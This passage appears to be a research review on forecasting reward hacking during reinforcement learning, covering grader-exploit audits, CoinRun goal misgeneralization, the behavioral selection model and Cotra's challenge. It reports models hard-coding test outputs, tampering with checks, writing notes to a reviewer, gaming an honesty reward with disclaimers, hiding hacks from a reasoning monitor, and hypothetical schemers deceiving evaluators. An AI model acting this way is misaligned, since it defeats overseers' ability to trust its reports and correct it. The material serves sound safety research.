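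A grader's size is a poor substitute for this test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 84.7% of the audit problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, accepted each of the 14 test answers on at most 1.5% of problems. Its highest exposure would have been below 0.17 rewarded tries per step, so the researchers did not train against it. All the audits together took about 12 hours on one small GPU.

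### Repairing a flaw and recomputing

Suppose an audit finds three exploits in a run with 256 answers per step.

| Exploit | Share of answers | Grader accepts | Rewarded tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| B | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| C | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 |

A developer who looked only at the grader would repair C and leave A, the most exposed exploit, in place. Repairing A is better, but B then becomes the most exposed. According to the timing curve from the judge study, this repair would delay the expected onset only from about step 52 to step 88. If the developer also repairs B, the remaining exposure is below the level at which any exploit took hold in that study's main runs. C could still become a problem in a longer run.

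Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of repair in four runs, each with one exploit blocked. In two runs, they blocked the exploit that the grader accepted most often, and the model learned the same exploit as it had without the block. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that the model had learned first, and it soon learned another. Recomputed exposure correctly predicted the new exploit in only one of these runs. Exposure doesn't account for how often the grader accepts ordinary answers, so a developer should also compare each exploit's acceptance rate with the average for all answers.

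These four runs support repairing several flaws at once until exposure falls to some chosen level, but a frontier developer can't determine from them what that level should be. The threshold in the judge study came from 300-step runs with one small model, and a longer run gives a model more chances to find each remaining exploit.

### Choosing a training order

When a flaw would take too many resources to repair, or nobody knows how to repair it, the developer can look for a training order that delays hacking. The main evidence for this step is Deng and colleagues' simulator, which used pilot runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter one.

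The simulator's forecasts of the median onset of hacking were much better than those from five real runs, but early onsets matter most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking becomes dominant. Deng and colleagues also scored forecasts of the step by which hacking would have become dominant in a fifth of runs. On these, the simulator was only slightly better than the five real runs, with a loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083 (lower is better).

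The simulator can also help a developer decide which prompts to inspect. In one of the coding environments, the model could see some example tests, and a program that passed only those tests earned full reward. Before training, most such programs were ordinary mistakes. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate during training. Counting rewarded errors before training would have drawn attention to the ordinary mistakes rather than the hard-coding.

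Deng and colleagues ranked prompts by how much rewarding a hack on each one raised the rate of hacking on the others. The examples they show from the top three prompts all contain hard-coding or similar shortcuts. Unlike exposure, this ranking accounts for transfer between tasks, but it requires completed pilot runs on the same prompts.

### Unlisted and rare exploits

A more capable model can find exploits that its developer did not think of. The judge study's 14 families of exploit were short pieces of text that a program could recognise, but a model that writes software and operates a computer can exploit a reward through a long series of actions, each of which may look harmless.

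Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during reinforcement learning, its Mythos Preview model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments.

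Auditing each environment separately could easily have missed the notes, because they appeared in tasks where there was no reason to expect them. Anthropic caught them early by watching the run, but still lost three days of training.

Training can also find and reward a rare exploit that a reasonably large audit would miss. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once, a developer must sample about 3/p answers, where p is the exploit's propensity. If the exploit appears once in 100,000 answers, the developer needs about 300,000 samples. A training run with 10,000 answers per step would produce it about once every ten steps from the beginning.

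Planting exploits in a copy of the model would make them common enough to study. Lyu and colleagues had to do this because the natural rates in their model were too low. The experiment can show which exploit grows fastest once the model tries it, but not how soon the unaltered model would start trying it. Propensities also change as the model learns. An exploit that requires skilled programming may have a propensity of zero at the start of a run, and the model may become capable of it halfway through.

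### Repairs that hide the exploit

A developer might try to prevent reward hacking by penalising the model whenever a monitor detects signs of it. If the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the hack.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for hacking accidentally affected the model's reasoning too. According to the main results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while hacking-associated features became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

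If we treat the 26% increase as an increase in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

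An audit should therefore measure exploits from what the model does, using a check that plays no part in training. A developer who recomputed propensities from the reasoning alone would have concluded that the penalty was working. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google analysed it afterwards, so it did not test a forecast.

### CoinRun and goals that earn the same reward

Even a perfect forecast of how a model behaves in training would not explain why it behaves that way, and its motive can affect what it does in new situations.

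The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end. They could still avoid the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue a goal the designers had not intended.

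The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so an audit of the reward would have found no flaw. The ambiguity came from the levels, as it did from the images in the star-and-moon case, and the remedy was similar. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A network can also learn a mixture of goals. In a related experiment, an agent was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout describes how a research team recorded predictions about this agent throughout their study of it. The agent was already trained, so the team was predicting what an existing network would do, not what training would produce.

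Moving the coin was enough to tell the two goals apart in CoinRun, but a similar test may not work on a model that understands its situation. DeepMind (2022) considers two hypothetical advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that pursues a different goal but knows they would penalise it for showing this. Both behave identically in training, so either could result from a reward that only favours the intended behaviour.

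### The behavioral selection model

The *behavioral selection model* is an attempt to reason about which motives training will produce. It has three premises.

1. A model's behaviour comes from many internal patterns of computation, each of which influences its actions in some situations. A motive is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to a particular result.
2. Training selects by consequences. It strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions and weakens the others.
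3. Some patterns are more likely to form than others for reasons unrelated to reward. They may be simpler, for example, or more common in the text the model learned from in pretraining.

On this account, one can forecast which motive a model will have by combining how well each motive's behaviour scores with how likely that motive is to form. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the motives that would score best into three families. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely connected with being selected by training. A *schemer* has another long-term goal and behaves well in training because that helps it gain influence later. The third family consists of mixtures of narrow drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, such as wanting to pass tests in coding tasks and to please the reader in conversation.

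The motive the developer intended will also score best if the reward never favours anything else. Suppose a model contains an intended motive and a reward-seeking one. In a very simple version of the theory, each training step multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by

exp(η(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ is the average reward for reward-seeking behaviour, r₂ is the average reward for intended behaviour, and η sets the speed of learning. If the two motives lead to the same actions, then r₁ = r₂ and the factor is 1. The odds stay where they started, however long training lasts.

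Suppose that 1% of tasks have a flaw that gives the reward-seeking motive a reward of 1 and the intended motive 0, and that both motives earn the same on all other tasks. With η = 1, the odds of reward-seeking rise about 20-fold in 300 steps and 22,000-fold in 1,000. Removing this pressure is a strong reason to repair the flaw, but the repair only makes the two motives' rewards equal again. To favour the intended motive, the developer would need to include tasks on which reward-seeking scores worse, or change which motive is more likely to form.

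The second premise is well supported for simple behaviours, since exposure experiments show that training strengthens whatever earned reward. It is less certain for motives. A motive gains an advantage over narrow habits only if reward on one task strengthens it on others, and the wrong programs in Zhang's coding experiment did not spread to other tasks.

The third premise is the weakest basis for a forecast because nobody has measured these starting odds. Redwood Research argues that a single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and that training would reinforce it in many situations. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of drives. A schemer also has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal. If training never requires it to act on that goal in any other way, this extra reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Pretraining on human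 text and on descriptions of how the model should behave could instead favour the intended motive. These arguments favour different motives, and none includes a numerical estimate.

Marty and colleagues could measure how hard digits and colours were to learn by scrambling one feature and leaving the other intact. But there is no obvious way to scramble "wants reward" without also scrambling "wants to do the task".

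### Tests that separate the motives

Situations in which the motives lead to different actions might break the tie. Redwood Research discusses *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if this makes the developers unwilling to release it. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

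Using the results in training might teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers. It might also favour models that pass the test for a different reason, such as wanting to be released. Redwood Research calls a model with this motive an influence-seeker, and expects it to be harder to notice than a reward-seeker because it will give up reward now to keep its influence.

Google's accidental penalty is a small-scale example of how this could happen. The penalty made a visible sign of hacking less common but did not reduce the hacking itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had a motive to hide anything, since training could have removed the words without one.

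Developers can avoid the problem by never using a test in training, but then they can use it only to detect that something has gone wrong. If every new version also fails, they must release a model they know to be misaligned, train against the test, or fall behind their competitors.

### Cotra's challenge

Ajeya Cotra (2022) argues in *Appendices* that a sufficiently capable model, trained on varied tasks with human feedback and automated rewards, will learn to do whatever scores best, including deceiving its evaluators. In Cotra's view, anyone who expects ordinary training to avoid this reward-seeking is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the highest reward. Anyone who knows this should be able to use it to make predictions.

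The challenge has four steps. A researcher first shows that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They then describe a form of reinforcement learning that should encourage the model to use this ability, such as rewarding it for approaching red objects. Next, they predict that the model will instead do another specific thing, such as approach purple objects because that goal is more natural for gradient descent. Finally, they train the model and confirm the prediction. Cotra would want to see many successes across different domains.

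CoinRun does not meet this standard. The agents learned an unintended goal, but that goal earned as much reward in training as the intended one, so gradient descent did not fall short of the highest reward. The same is true of another maze experiment Cotra mentions, in which an agent followed an object's colour rather than its shape after the two had been equally reliable in training.

Some of the judge study's recorded predictions come closer. In four of the runs with two planted exploits, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would first learn the exploit that the grader accepted less often (61% against 90% of the time in one pair, and 69% against 86% in the other). They had thus predicted a specific failure to find the most highly rewarded behaviour.

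This experiment is still far from what Cotra asked for. The exploits were fixed pieces of text, not goals. The model learned the lower-reward exploit first because the researchers had arranged for it to produce that one more often from the start. By the end of three of the four runs, the higher-reward exploit had taken over, so the failure was mostly temporary, as one would expect from Cotra's argument.

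Critics of arguments from selection reply that a behaviour's high reward doesn't show that training will reach it. The *Countdown-Code* experiments support this in small models. Tampering with the check was always rewarded, yet six of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning never learned to do it. But this reply doesn't meet the challenge, because nobody predicted which six models would fail to discover the tampering.

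Those who agree with Cotra can answer that such failures should become rarer as models improve. A model that understands how its developers grade it can work out what the grader will accept and try it, so it doesn't have to find an exploit by chance. For this reason, Cotra gives little weight to experiments on small models. In a deliberately extreme analogy, Cotra compares them to experiments that aliens run on mice to find out whether an approaching human spaceship is dangerous.

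If that is right, then successful forecasts on small models are also weak evidence about frontier models, whichever side they support. The claim that capable models will seek reward is a forecast about what training produces, and researchers could test it with the same four steps. They would first specify a reward, a model and a new situation in which reward-seeking leads to an unusual action, and then check whether the model takes that action.

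A few people have put numbers on their expectations. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* gives guesses about which goals a hypothetical future model, Agent-3, would learn. It allows for mixtures, such as a model that weighs several goals against each other or follows different ones in different circumstances. The forecasters say they are extremely uncertain. Nobody can score their guesses until a comparable model exists and researchers can reliably determine its goals.

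### What frontier laboratories and their evaluators have tested

Most recent evidence about frontier models describes how finished models behave and includes no forecasts. These measurements could be used to score forecasts if developers recorded before training the rates of misbehaviour they expected, and published those predictions afterwards.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to forecasting because they estimate the chance of future harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second of these reports, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher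 risk. Neither judgement predicts which exploit or motive a training run will produce. The absence of a rare catastrophe would also be almost no evidence that a low estimate was correct.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) studied how different kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations, using older Claude models and a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical problems reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the two tasks were quite different. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the score, but did not improve results on separate audits.

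This controlled experiment examined what models generalise from, so it is more useful for forecasting than a measurement of one finished model's behaviour. It suggests that developers can make good behaviour more likely in new situations without changing the reward. They would need to do this when the reward favours two motives equally. However, the experiment did not score predictions made before training, and a developer who had looked only at the test could not have told which kind of training would carry over to new situations.

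No frontier laboratory appears to have predicted before training which exploits one of its production models would learn, then published the prediction with a score. The closest practice in regular use is Anthropic's review of environments, which checks for flaws but doesn't predict which ones a model will exploit. The closest published forecast connected to a frontier developer is the SimHack study. Two of its three researchers work at Google Research, and the third did the work there. They tested their simulator on another company's Qwen3 models, in coding environments whose loopholes they already knew.
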